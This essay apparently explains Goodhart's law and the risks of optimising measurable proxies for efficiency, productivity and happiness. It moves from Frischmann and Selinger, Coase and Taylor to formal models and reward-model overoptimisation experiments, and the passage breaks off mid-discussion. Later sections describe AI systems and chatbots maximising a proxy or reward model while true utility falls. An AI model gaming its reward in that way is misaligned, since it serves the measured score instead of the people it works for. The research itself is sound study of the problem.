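# Efficiency, productivity and happiness as measured goals for technology, and the risk of optimising for them

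## The three goals and the measures that stand in for them

Efficiency, productivity and happiness are three common justifications for technologies that organise social life, such as navigation apps, scheduling software, social media feeds and chatbots. None is easy to observe, so managers and programmers work with proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the goals, such as dollars saved, parcels per hour or thumbs-up clicks. Optimising a proxy means choosing whatever raises it most. This often serves the goal well, but it sometimes damages the goal. Economists, psychologists, anthropologists and computer scientists have all described how this damage happens, mostly under the name Goodhart's law.

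Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, argue that efficiency, productivity and happiness are becoming the agenda of "smart" technology. *Utopia?* (Frischmann and Selinger, 2016) asks readers to imagine that, over the next few decades, engineers gradually build smart environments that do what their promoters promise. No machine becomes sentient or enslaves anybody. The environments spread and connect until they cover everywhere people live, and the people who build and run them aim throughout for optimal levels of all three goals.

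Frischmann and Selinger generously assume that the technology works. They object to its purpose and to how little these systems would leave people to decide for themselves, rather than to possible bugs. They call this future plausible and add that a change of direction is always possible.

Frischmann and Selinger (2018), in *Re-Engineering Humanity*, extended the argument to fitness trackers, electronic contracts, social media and autonomous cars. Frischmann's short version for general readers, *Algorithm and Blues* in Scientific American, uses the more everyday example of a supermarket queue. A faster checkout saves minutes, but the queue also gave shoppers time to talk to one another or reconsider a purchase. A count of minutes leaves out both. Time to reconsider is an unmeasured feature, meaning one that matters to the goal but is not included in the proxy.

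### Coase, Taylor and Nozick

Frischmann and Selinger pair each goal with a twentieth-century thinker. For efficiency, they choose the Nobel-winning economist Ronald Coase and the world without transaction costs that he imagined. Transaction costs are the costs of a deal beyond the price itself: discovering prices, negotiating, drawing up contracts, inspecting, and settling disputes. The Coase theorem concerns what would happen if these costs were zero.

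Suppose a confectioner earns $100 a day from a noisy machine, and the noise costs the doctor next door $60 a day in lost income. If the law gives the doctor a right to quiet, the confectioner can buy permission for between $60 and $100, and the machine runs. If the law lets the confectioner make noise, the doctor would have to offer at least $100 to stop it, which is more than quiet is worth to the doctor, so the machine still runs. Bargaining leads to the arrangement that produces the most wealth whoever holds the right, although the right still determines who ends up richer. But if the deal costs $50 a day to negotiate and enforce, that exceeds the $40 gain from trade, so a doctor with a right to quiet keeps the quiet, and the outcome depends on the legal rule.

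Coase was interested in economies where transaction costs are positive. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) called the theorem "infamous", credited the economist George Stigler with naming and formulating it, and described it as a "stepping stone" to studying such economies. He used the frictionless world as a baseline for comparing real institutions. He was not arguing in favour of friction. He treated money as a way to reduce the cost of barter, and he thought that a large part of economic activity exists to reduce transaction costs or get round them. But he also pointed out that trading on a stock exchange is quick because the exchange regulates in detail what its members may trade, when, and on what terms.

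Frischmann and Selinger know all this. They claim that other people, including Stigler, turned Coase's baseline into an ideal, so that removing transaction costs came to seem worthwhile in itself. They concede that intellectual influence is hard to trace and that they may be treating several influences as one. The historical argument is thin, but the thesis can hold without it, since many designers who have never heard of Coase work on removing steps from checkout pages.

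A more serious problem is how far they stretch the concept of transaction costs. They count "nudging", which means arranging choices so that people make fewer mistakes, as a way of reducing these costs, including those between a person and their future self. They admit that this goes well beyond market deals. If any effort of dealing with others or with oneself can be a transaction cost, almost everything in life qualifies. Frischmann and Selinger would reply that this is what they fear.

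Frischmann and Selinger trace productivity to Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who timed workmen's movements and redesigned their jobs from the results. Taylor (1911) wrote in *The Principles of Scientific Management* that the man had come first until then, but that "in the future the system must be first". Frischmann and Selinger quote the line, which does sound like the world they imagine, but leave out what comes next, where Taylor says that the first object of any good system is to develop first-class men. His introduction does support their claim that the method was bound to spread beyond the factory, since he recommended it for homes, farms, churches, charities, universities and government departments.

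Taylor's opening chapter also contains a clear example of a count replacing a goal. He begins with "maximum prosperity", which he defines broadly as lasting success for the firm, higher wages, and the development of each worker towards the highest grade of work their abilities allow. A few paragraphs later, he defines a person's highest state of efficiency as the state in which "he is turning out his largest daily output". Taylor gives no argument for this step, saying only that nobody would deny it.

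Taylor's best-known count was of pig iron at the Bethlehem Steel Company, where he describes a gang of about 75 men carrying iron bars of about 92 pounds each up a plank into a railway car. He estimated that a first-class man could load 47½ long tons (of 2,240 pounds each) a day. That is more than 1,150 bars, or about one every half-minute through a ten-hour day. So many readers doubted the figure that Taylor added a note defending it.

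Still, Taylor had a better case than his reputation suggests. Employers of the time mostly paid by the day, and workers responded by deliberately working slowly, which he called "soldiering". He timed one energetic man who walked to work at three to four miles an hour but slowed to about one mile an hour when pushing an empty wheelbarrow back for its next load. Seen this way, Taylor was replacing attendance, a proxy that had already failed, with another proxy, output.

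He also pointed to gains. He wrote that before shoe machinery, a workman mostly went barefoot and might buy a new pair of shoes once in five years, whereas afterwards working-class families bought one or two pairs per person a year and the trade employed relatively more men. He promised examples of firms whose workers earned 30 to 100 per cent more than similar men nearby. But the historian Lara Freidenfelds, in Nursing Clio's *Are Our Smart Devices Turning Us into Dumb Humans?* (2018), writes that employers of that era mainly used efficiency measures to get more out of workers with little autonomy, usually for no extra pay.

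On happiness, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether anyone would plug into an "experience machine" that could supply any experience they wanted. He was challenging the view that only how life feels from the inside matters. Frischmann and Selinger fear a version of the machine that nobody has to plug into because everyone lives inside it.

An experiment that Frischmann and Selinger cite, by Max Pfeiffer of the University of Hanover, shows the three goals working together. Pfeiffer steered students through a park by running electrical current into a thigh muscle, which turned them left or right without any decision on their part. He hoped to free walkers from staring at maps on their phones. The system did free their attention, but most of the volunteers wanted to use it to check email as they walked, which would put them back on their phones. Frischmann and Selinger expect employers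 to make similar use of the commuting time that driverless cars free up.

### From the definitions to the counts

Economists have two standard definitions of efficiency, neither of which mentions speed. An arrangement is *Pareto efficient* when no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. This is a very strict test for reforms, because a single loser blocks the change, but a very lax one for the status quo. Even an economy in which one person owns everything is Pareto efficient if giving any of it up would make the owner worse off.

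Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test in 1939. A change passes if the winners gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. They do not have to pay. If $v_i$ is the sum person $i$ would give to have the change (negative for people who would need money to put up with it), the Kaldor-Hicks condition is

$$\sum_i v_i > 0.$$

Suppose 1,000 commuters each value a new road at $5 a day, and 40 tenants along the route would each accept it only for $100 a day. The total benefit is $5,000 a day and the total cost is $4,000, so the road passes, even though the tenants lose sleep and receive no compensation. The amounts also depend on what people can afford, so five minutes of a rich commuter's time will tend to count for more than five minutes of a poor tenant's.

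Most cost-benefit analysis rests on the Kaldor-Hicks idea, which compares total gains with total losses. Those totals are difficult to observe, so in practice people usually count money spent or time saved. Unlike the Pareto standard, Kaldor-Hicks already ignores how gains and losses are distributed. A navigation app that minimises travel time also ignores nearly everything else, including the preference of a driver who would have paid to take a slower road with a view.

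Productivity has a simpler definition, output per unit of input. For labour it is $P = Y/L$, where $Y$ is the amount (or value) that workers produce and $L$ is the hours they work. If a firm makes 10 per cent more with 20 per cent more hours, its productivity falls by about 8 per cent. Taylor blurred the distinction between output and productivity. He first described the ideal as doing the work with the smallest combined expenditure of human effort, natural resources and capital. He then claimed to restate this as getting the largest possible output from each man and machine, but the two are equivalent only if nobody is working harder.

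Rates such as units per hour compare output with input but usually ignore quality and strain. Where output is hard to count, as in teaching, nursing or programming, managers often measure activity instead, such as calls made, messages sent or hours logged in. Activity is mostly an input, so treating it as output can make less productive work look more productive. If managers count lines of code, a programmer who solves a problem in ten lines looks worse than one who needs two hundred.

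Happiness is the least settled of the three goals. Philosophers have taken it to mean pleasant feeling, satisfaction with one's life, or a life that actually goes well, and a person can have one of these without the others. Social scientists mostly measure it by asking people, for example to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Companies have cheaper data on whether users click, keep watching, come back or press the thumbs-up button, but these measures are less direct than a survey question about happiness. A click shows that something was more tempting than the alternatives on the screen at that moment, and a thumbs-up for a chatbot's reply shows that the user liked it before acting on it.

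### Goodhart's law and its relatives

These problems don't make it a mistake to use proxies. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator as a set of statistics that can serve as a proxy for something nobody can measure directly. It also describes a familiar cycle in which enthusiasts expect indicators to guide society rationally, then become unduly pessimistic when social change doesn't follow. Goodhart's law, at least in its best-known form, belongs to the pessimistic stage of that cycle.

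The original version was narrower. In the early 1970s central banks adopted targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of that, but the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that any regularity of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

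*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted without attribution, calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. According to Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart told an interviewer that he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, a worked-out economic argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships observed under the old policy are a poor guide to what will happen under the new one. Goodhart adds that the authorities have incentives too. They want to be seen to meet the targets they announce, and may ignore it when somebody manipulates the figures.

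The relationship can be real before it collapses. Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that it may depend heavily on the institutions in place when statisticians collected the data, and a new policy changes those institutions.

The popular version of Goodhart's law comes from another field. In *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, Hoskin (1996) wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and linked this to the modern practice of holding people to account by numbers. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) took up the idea in *'Improving ratings'*, which is about the growing audit of British universities, and gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart was describing a statistical relationship between two quantities, whereas Strathern's sentence covers every measure. As a universal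 statement it is false, as the thermostat example below will show.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s while studying how governments evaluate social programmes. His conclusion, now known as Campbell's law, is that the more that decisions depend on a social indicator, the more pressure people put on the indicator and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. He illustrated both effects with police departments under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. Some officers made the statistic unreliable by not recording complaints until they had solved them. Worse, the pressure distorted justice itself, because a burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed.

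*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of the mechanisms involved in these stories, using $G$ for the goal and $M$ for the metric, or proxy.

*Regressional* Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. Let $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error. Anyone who selects for high $M$ selects partly for high $G$ and partly for lucky error. If both are normally distributed around zero, with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the expected goal at a given score $m$ is

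$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, m.$$

Suppose an employer hires the top scorer on a test that is half ability and half luck. If that person scored 20 points above average, the employer should expect their ability to be 10 points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. But it is mild, because in this simple model the top scorer is still the best choice, and stricter selection still raises the expected ability of the person hired.

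Selection can do real damage when it pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *extremal* Goodhart. For someone who is very overweight, a falling number on the bathroom scales usually goes with better health, but a person who keeps pushing the number down will eventually starve. Manheim and Garrabrant's own example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge can withstand, so readings near the limit go with more damage than the earlier data would suggest.

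In *causal* Goodhart, the person using the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its relationship to the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades, for example, raises the grades without teaching the pupils anything. A subtler case is a teacher who drills general test-taking skill. Scores on two different tests would both rise, but each would probably become a poorer guide to the other. This can happen without ignorance or bad luck. Someone who understands a wind map perfectly could build so many windmills according to it that they change the wind and make the map inaccurate.

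The last variant is *adversarial* Goodhart, where somebody else has goals of their own. The French government of colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat's tail, as proof that a catcher had removed a rat from the sewers. Tailless rats soon appeared around the city, presumably because catchers had left them alive to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. The neuroscientist Oliver Braganza presents this as a well-documented case in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). (Manheim and Garrabrant call the better-known tale of a bounty on cobras in colonial India only "supposed".) Raising one's score without serving the goal is called gaming, and adversarial Goodhart is the variant closest to Campbell's law.

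Real cases combine these mechanisms, and the monetary targets plausibly involved at least three. Targeting changed how the economy behaved, and it gave people new reasons to adjust to the target. Each central bank had also chosen the measure with the best record so far. Because the best record among several is partly luck, some deterioration in the chosen measures was to be expected from regression to the mean alone. This makes Goodhart's observation somewhat less surprising, although regression can hardly explain relationships that broke down completely.

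For all four variants, the size of the effect depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard and how widely someone searches for options that score higher. Manheim and Garrabrant say this makes the subject especially important for artificial intelligence, because AI increases the power available for the search.

Some measures remain good after they become targets. Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure. The number of infections likewise remains a very good measure of success for a campaign to eliminate smallpox. Central banks have mostly given up intermediate targets like the money supply and now target inflation, which has its own problems but not the one Goodhart noticed. Davies argues that in these cases the target is the thing people care about, rather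 than something they believe moves with it. He applies the same reasoning to schools, where he sees "teaching to the test" as a failure to test for the outcomes people want.

This seems right but incomplete, and Davies himself says that it does not rule out gaming. Two further features probably help. First, a thermostat holds the temperature at a set level, as an inflation target does for inflation, so nothing drives the measure to an extreme. Second, the thing being measured has little chance to interfere, since a room cannot deliberately distort the thermostat's reading. Smallpox counts are easier to distort. If a government paid local officials for low counts, some cases would soon go unreported, and the number of reported infections would fall below the actual number.

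### The case for measurable goals

Welfare economists, who study how to judge whether a policy makes people better off, have a strong defence of goals like these, which rests partly on how general the goals are. Almost any purpose takes time, money and effort, so a society that wastes less of them has more for whatever its members value, and nobody in charge needs to decide what that is. Frank Gilbreth, the motion-study expert, made the same point in everyday terms when someone asked him what he wanted to save time for. According to Freidenfelds in Nursing Clio, he listed work, education, beauty, art and pleasure, and finally mumblety-peg, a boys' pastime, for those who loved it most.

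Comparison may be the more important part. A government with a fixed budget has to choose between a flood barrier and a clinic, and without some common unit the choice depends on which one has the better advocates. Suppose one safety rule saves a life for every $2 million it costs and another for every $50 million. Spending $100 million on the cheaper rule saves 50 people, against two for the other. An official who finds it distasteful to compare lives with money, and splits the sum evenly, saves 26, and the distaste has cost 24 lives. The same reasoning supports the Kaldor-Hicks test against the complaint about uncompensated losers. If a government applies it to hundreds of projects, and the losers differ from one to the next, most people should come out ahead over time. (If the same tenants always live by the road, they won't.)

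The third part concerns power. A minister who must publish an estimate of costs and benefits gives opponents something to check. A judgement such as "this suits the character of the neighbourhood" gives them much less, and judgements of that kind have often favoured people with connections. Measuring happiness similarly lets people report on their own lives instead of leaving an expert to judge how well they are doing, and a poor person's answer counts as much as a rich person's. Davies asks people who support affirmative action but oppose quotas how a university can claim to care whom it admits if it never measures this. He also doubts that large organisations have an alternative to measurement. A manager can run something small on a general sense of how things are going, but past a certain size nobody can keep track of the whole system.

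These arguments show that large institutions need measures and that refusing to compare options also harms people. They don't show that efficiency, productivity and happiness cover everything worth comparing, or that a measure good enough for choosing between two flood barriers is good enough for a system that adjusts itself to the measure every second. Frischmann grants in Scientific American that road congestion may be pure waste and that happiness counts. So the disagreement is mostly about how far the three goals should reach into ordinary life and how hard to pursue them.

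### Criticisms of the book

Nicholas Carr, a critic of automation, called *Re-Engineering Humanity* balanced in his foreword, and the legal scholar Tim Wu considered it the decade's deepest treatment of its subject. Critics most often complain that it argues by slippery slope, from small conveniences that people accept today to a world that nobody would have chosen.

Donald Clark, who writes about technology in education, makes this the centre of his review, *Re-engineering Humanity by Brett Frischmann and Evan Seliger* (2020). He calls the book's treatment of Taylorism a bit of a straw man and says that it largely ignores the benefits of new technology. He considers saving time and raising productivity "admirable aims" and names areas that need them, such as marking and student support. He nonetheless found the book's case detailed and well argued.

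Riggio (2018), in *Humanity's Halting Problem*, also criticises the phrase "slippery slope", but from nearly the opposite side. He agrees that Silicon Valley treats efficiency as the highest good, and wants a more radical book. He calls the slippery slope a textbook fallacy because it merges distinct actions into one. His deeper objection is political. People on a slope simply fall, so the image hides the companies that build these systems and profit from them. He prefers "path of least resistance", because firms find out what people would like to avoid doing, build an easier route, and earn money when people take it.

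Frischmann and Selinger openly make a slippery-slope argument, and a chapter of *Re-Engineering Humanity* has "slippery-sloped path" in its title. Such arguments are not always fallacious. They are as good as the reasons for thinking that each step makes the next one likely, and they weaken quickly with length. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance, given the one before, the chance of all five happening is about 33 per cent. Frischmann and Selinger do offer mechanisms. People get used to each change and adjust what they want, and employers raise their expectations when workers have time to spare. Riggio's commercial motive would strengthen the chain considerably. The argument mostly lacks measurements of how strong these links are. Pfeiffer's volunteers and their email offer suggestive evidence, but the volunteers were only a few students in a park.

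Ignas Kalpokas, a political theorist who reviewed the book for the LSE, thought that its claims might look alarmist at first but that its examples from home, school and work supported them. He thought Frischmann and Selinger's proposed remedy, a "new humanism" to restore dignity and autonomy, was underdeveloped.

Another charge is that critics of this kind idealise the life that technology replaces. Clark and Riggio don't make this charge, and Freidenfelds, a friend of Frischmann's who shares his general concern, comes closest to it. She objects to a passage warning that smart kitchens may discourage people from cultivating culinary skills. She replies that women spent hours a day cultivating those skills for centuries, and nobody worried about what the men were missing. She would rather have spent the time singing in a choir. Frischmann and Selinger propose testing each new technology by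 asking whether it leads people to behave like simple machines. She thinks this test can only allow a change or resist it, and that applying it to one innovation at a time protects an existing order that suits some people much better than others.

Selinger, at least, takes this kind of objection seriously, and in *Whose Body Is in the Analog World?* (2023) criticised the author David Sax for praising analogue life from a position of privilege. Freidenfelds proposes asking the question of all of a person's daily activities, old and new, and of the alternatives realistically open to that person. A single mother with two jobs may find more humanity in a microwave dinner eaten with her children than in a homemade one that she cooks frantically while they watch television. For someone who loves to cook, saving the same half-hour could be a loss, but a count of minutes would record the two savings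 as equal.

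## A mathematical model of maximising an incomplete measure

An incomplete measure can be harmless. A supermarket that measures only checkout time, for example, may still please its customers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when maximising an incomplete measure far enough is bound to do damage. The paper is about AI systems whose designers cannot write down everything they want, but the mathematics applies equally to a firm or a government department.

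The model describes the world by $n$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, one for each feature that people care about. True utility $u(s)$, which represents the goal, rises with every feature. The proxy $\hat u(s)$ rises with $k$ of the features, where $k < n$, and ignores the rest. Because resources are finite, a cost function $c(s)$ also rises with every feature, and only states with $c(s) \le 0$ are feasible. Each feature $i$ has a floor $b_i$, the lowest value it can take. An optimiser, which could be an algorithm or an organisation, starts from a state $s^0$ and moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

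### Why unmeasured features fall to their minimum

Suppose the optimiser settles at a state $s$ where some unmeasured feature $j$ is still above its floor. Now lower that feature by a small amount $\delta$. The proxy stays the same, because it ignores $j$, but the cost falls. The saving can pay for raising some measured feature $i$ by a small amount $\gamma$. Writing $e_i$ for one unit of feature $i$, the new state is

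$$s' = s - \delta e_j + \gamma e_i, \qquad c(s') \le 0, \qquad \hat u(s') > \hat u(s).$$

So $s$ did not maximise the proxy. The same argument applies to any state with an unmeasured feature above its floor, so the optimiser can only settle at a state where $s_j = b_j$ for every unmeasured feature.

The unmeasured features fall because they use resources that could raise the proxy, even if nobody is malicious and the measurements are accurate. But the argument assumes that every feature uses up resources, which is sometimes false. A school that sets more and more homework to raise test scores may not measure its pupils' sleep, but exhausted pupils score badly. Up to a point, more sleep makes a given score easier to reach, so the theorem does not apply. The school would still tend to settle on the amount of sleep that is best for scores, which may be less than is best for the children.

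Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose the four features start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18, and none can fall below zero. Shifting attention towards the two measured features helps at first, and the total peaks at 20 when all four equal 5. The process ends with the measured features at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of features as the proxy, and true utility eventually fell below its starting level each time.

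### An example with happiness and beauty

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a smaller example to examine what the theorem establishes. There are two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x + y$, both floors are zero, and the resource limit is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

Each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before, so true utility is highest when the resources are split evenly. Then $2^x = 2^y = 10$, so both features are about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64.

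Beauty is hard to measure, so suppose the optimiser maximises happiness alone. Beauty then falls to zero, which uses $2^0 = 1$ of the 20 units and leaves 19 for happiness. This gives $x = \log_2 19 \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, so true utility is about 4.25. At that point, giving up a small amount of happiness would add about 19 times as much beauty, but it would lower the proxy.

The model doesn't specify a route. One natural route from $(3, 3)$ uses the spare resources first and then gives up beauty one unit at a time:

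| Step | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spend the spare resources on happiness | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Give up one unit of beauty | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Give up a second | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Give up a third | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving up the first unit of beauty raises happiness by 0.42 units, while giving up the third raises it by only 0.08. Happiness rises at every step, so anyone tracking only this proxy would see only improvement.

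Neth defines two measures of the damage. If $s^*$ is the state that maximises the proxy, then

$$\text{ideal loss} = \max_s u(s) - u(s^*), \qquad \text{actual loss} = u(s^0) - u(s^*).$$

The ideal loss is the true utility of the best possible state minus that of the result, or $6.64 - 4.25 \approx 2.40$, wherever the optimiser started. It is also the most utility worth giving up to discover true utility and maximise that instead. The actual loss uses the status quo in place of the best possible state. It is $6 - 4.25 = 1.75$ starting from $(3, 3)$, but $4 - 4.25 = -0.25$ starting from $(2, 2)$. The negative loss is a small gain, so even a lopsided improvement can be worthwhile if the starting point is poor enough. But on the same kind of route from $(2, 2)$, true utility would rise from 4 to 6 before falling to 4.25, so most of the available gain would be lost.

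### The conditions for harm

Driving unmeasured features to their floors is bad only if the floors themselves are bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell addressed this with a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It concerns the set of all states that reach at least a given level of true utility and satisfy the cost limit, ignoring the floors. For every level, however low, this set must include its own boundary and be bounded in every direction. Loosely, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that either exceeds the cost limit or has less true utility than the given level.

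In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if Compactness holds and an unmeasured feature has a low enough minimum value, maximising the proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level. They also proved that this is not guaranteed without Compactness. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer's rough summary of the theorem was that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists.

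Neth finds Compactness too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because the outcome depends on the lowest value an unmeasured feature can take. The happiness example satisfies Compactness, yet maximising happiness from $(2, 2)$ increases true utility, because beauty cannot fall below zero. If beauty could fall to $-5$, true utility would end at about $-0.68$. So we can infer from Compactness what would happen if things could get bad enough, but not whether they can.

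It is too strong because it excludes any true utility that has a lower limit. Neth replaces $x + y$ with

$$\sigma(x + y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x+y)}},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1 but ranks every state exactly as before. Maximising happiness still leads to the same inferior corner. But every state now has utility above zero, so the collection for level zero includes all affordable states, which stretch to infinity, and Compactness fails. A condition that can fail when someone merely renumbers the same ranking cannot be what explains the harm.

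Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every possible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmeasured feature is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmeasured feature is above its floor now, and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present state.

Minimal Balance guarantees a positive ideal loss, because maximising the proxy puts every unmeasured feature at its floor, and the best state keeps at least one above its floor. Actual Balance guarantees a positive actual loss. The happiness example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point. It satisfies Actual Balance from $(3, 3)$, where true utility is 6 and no state without beauty has a true utility above 4.25, but not from $(2, 2)$.

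Both replacements require less precision about value than Compactness does. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance requires only the notion of a best state. Actual Balance is close to assuming the conclusion, though, because it assumes that certain states are worse than the present one, and the theorem adds that the optimiser will end up in one of them. Dividing the argument this way is still useful because people can investigate each half. In a real case, they can ask whether resources spent on the proxy come out of the unmeasured feature, and how low that feature could go before law, custom or somebody else's budget stopped the decline.

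### What the model leaves out

The results describe how the process ends, and Neth is clear that they don't show how quickly it gets there. True utility may rise for decades before it falls, or fall from the first day. The model also omits strategic behaviour, such as gaming the proxy, hiding information or reacting to being measured. Economists have other models for that, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects the two literatures through work on principals who must design incentives for agents they cannot fully observe. The model also leaves out outside events, which might interrupt the optimiser or make things worse for unrelated reasons. The NeurIPS reviewers were favourable overall but had doubts about how far the results applied to real systems.

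Neth nevertheless concludes that procedures such as cost-benefit analysis often defeat themselves in the long run because they maximise proxies. This seems too broad a conclusion for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. An official choosing between a flood barrier and a clinic is comparing two projects that other people designed for other reasons, and probably neither has every unmeasured feature at its minimum. Optimisation pressure is also low when there are only two options. The argument applies better to a system that can search millions of options and keep adjusting, which is also the case Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had in mind.

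A proxy can also include every feature but get the trade-offs wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extend the model to this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They prove that any state on the frontier, where no feature can rise without another falling, maximises some proxy of this kind. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant using a proxy that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Maximising one such proxy produces as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

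Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that they are likely. Neth's example suggests why the difference matters. A proxy of $4x + y$, which overweights happiness by a factor of four, leads to $(4, 2)$ and a true utility of 6, fairly close to the best possible 6.64. Beauty falls to zero only when the weight on happiness reaches 19 times the weight on beauty. In this example, at least, giving beauty too little weight is much better than leaving it out.

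### Errors in the measure

So far the proxy has measured its chosen features perfectly. In the earlier hiring test, the proxy was the goal plus a random error. Stricter selection kept raising the expected ability of the person hired, but that result depends on large errors being very rare.

Suppose a million job applicants have true quality spread evenly from 0 to 100. A test measures quality exactly, except that for one applicant in a thousand a clerical error adds a random amount to the score, from hundreds to thousands of points. The top 10 per cent of scorers have an average quality of about 95. In the top 0.2 per cent, half are excellent applicants and half have scores raised by errors, so the average quality is about 75. Everyone in the top 0.1 per cent has a score raised by an error, and their average quality is about 50, so an employer this selective does no better than choosing at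 random.

Errors like these are called *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks slowly as the value grows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves results of this kind for several distributions. In one case, the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection gets stronger, the expected value of the goal first rises, then drops sharply, and finally returns to the average of an unselected group.

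They derive a rule of thumb from such cases. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. But these limits depend heavily on the distributions. When the goal in their calculations also had a heavy tail, though a thinner one than the error, selection became harmful only at around one in four million.

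Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, sort the possibilities into four regimes:

| Regime | What happens as selection gets stricter | A case where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum | The goal has a heavy tail and the error a light one |
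| Benign | The proxy stops distinguishing between top scorers, but the goal keeps rising | Goal and error are both normal, and the goal varies more |
| Weak | The goal stays short of its maximum | The error has the heavier tail and is independent of the goal |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum | The error has a heavy tail and tends to be large where the goal is low |

The job applicants illustrate the weak regime because their average quality ends at 50 rather than zero. Earlier, El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" more loosely, for any stage at which further selection does harm.

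Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, summarise these results by saying that optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's. This is a fair summary when the errors are independent of the goal, but it can fail when they are not. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, the goal falls *faster* when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the selection threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter with one setting of the tail, and to a sixteenth with a lighter tail. The errors in this case are largest for the worst options, so selecting for a high score directly selects for bad options.

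Feedback may be one source of such errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm that changes its user's tastes, and scored 100,000 versions of it with a measure that underestimated how easily tastes shift. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction, but the version with the highest measured score achieved a real score of only 986, when the best available was 56,539. They describe this result as suggestive rather than compelling, because the simulation represented the user with only a couple of equations.

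### Experiments on learned reward models

Chatbot developers commonly ask people to choose between pairs of answers, train a "reward model" to predict the choices, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for what people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports an early experiment that measured what happens when developers optimise heavily for this score.

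Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, the language model is trained to write answers that score higher. In both cases, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

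For best-of-$n$, the gold score followed a simple curve,

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The distance $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully at $n = 60{,}000$. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

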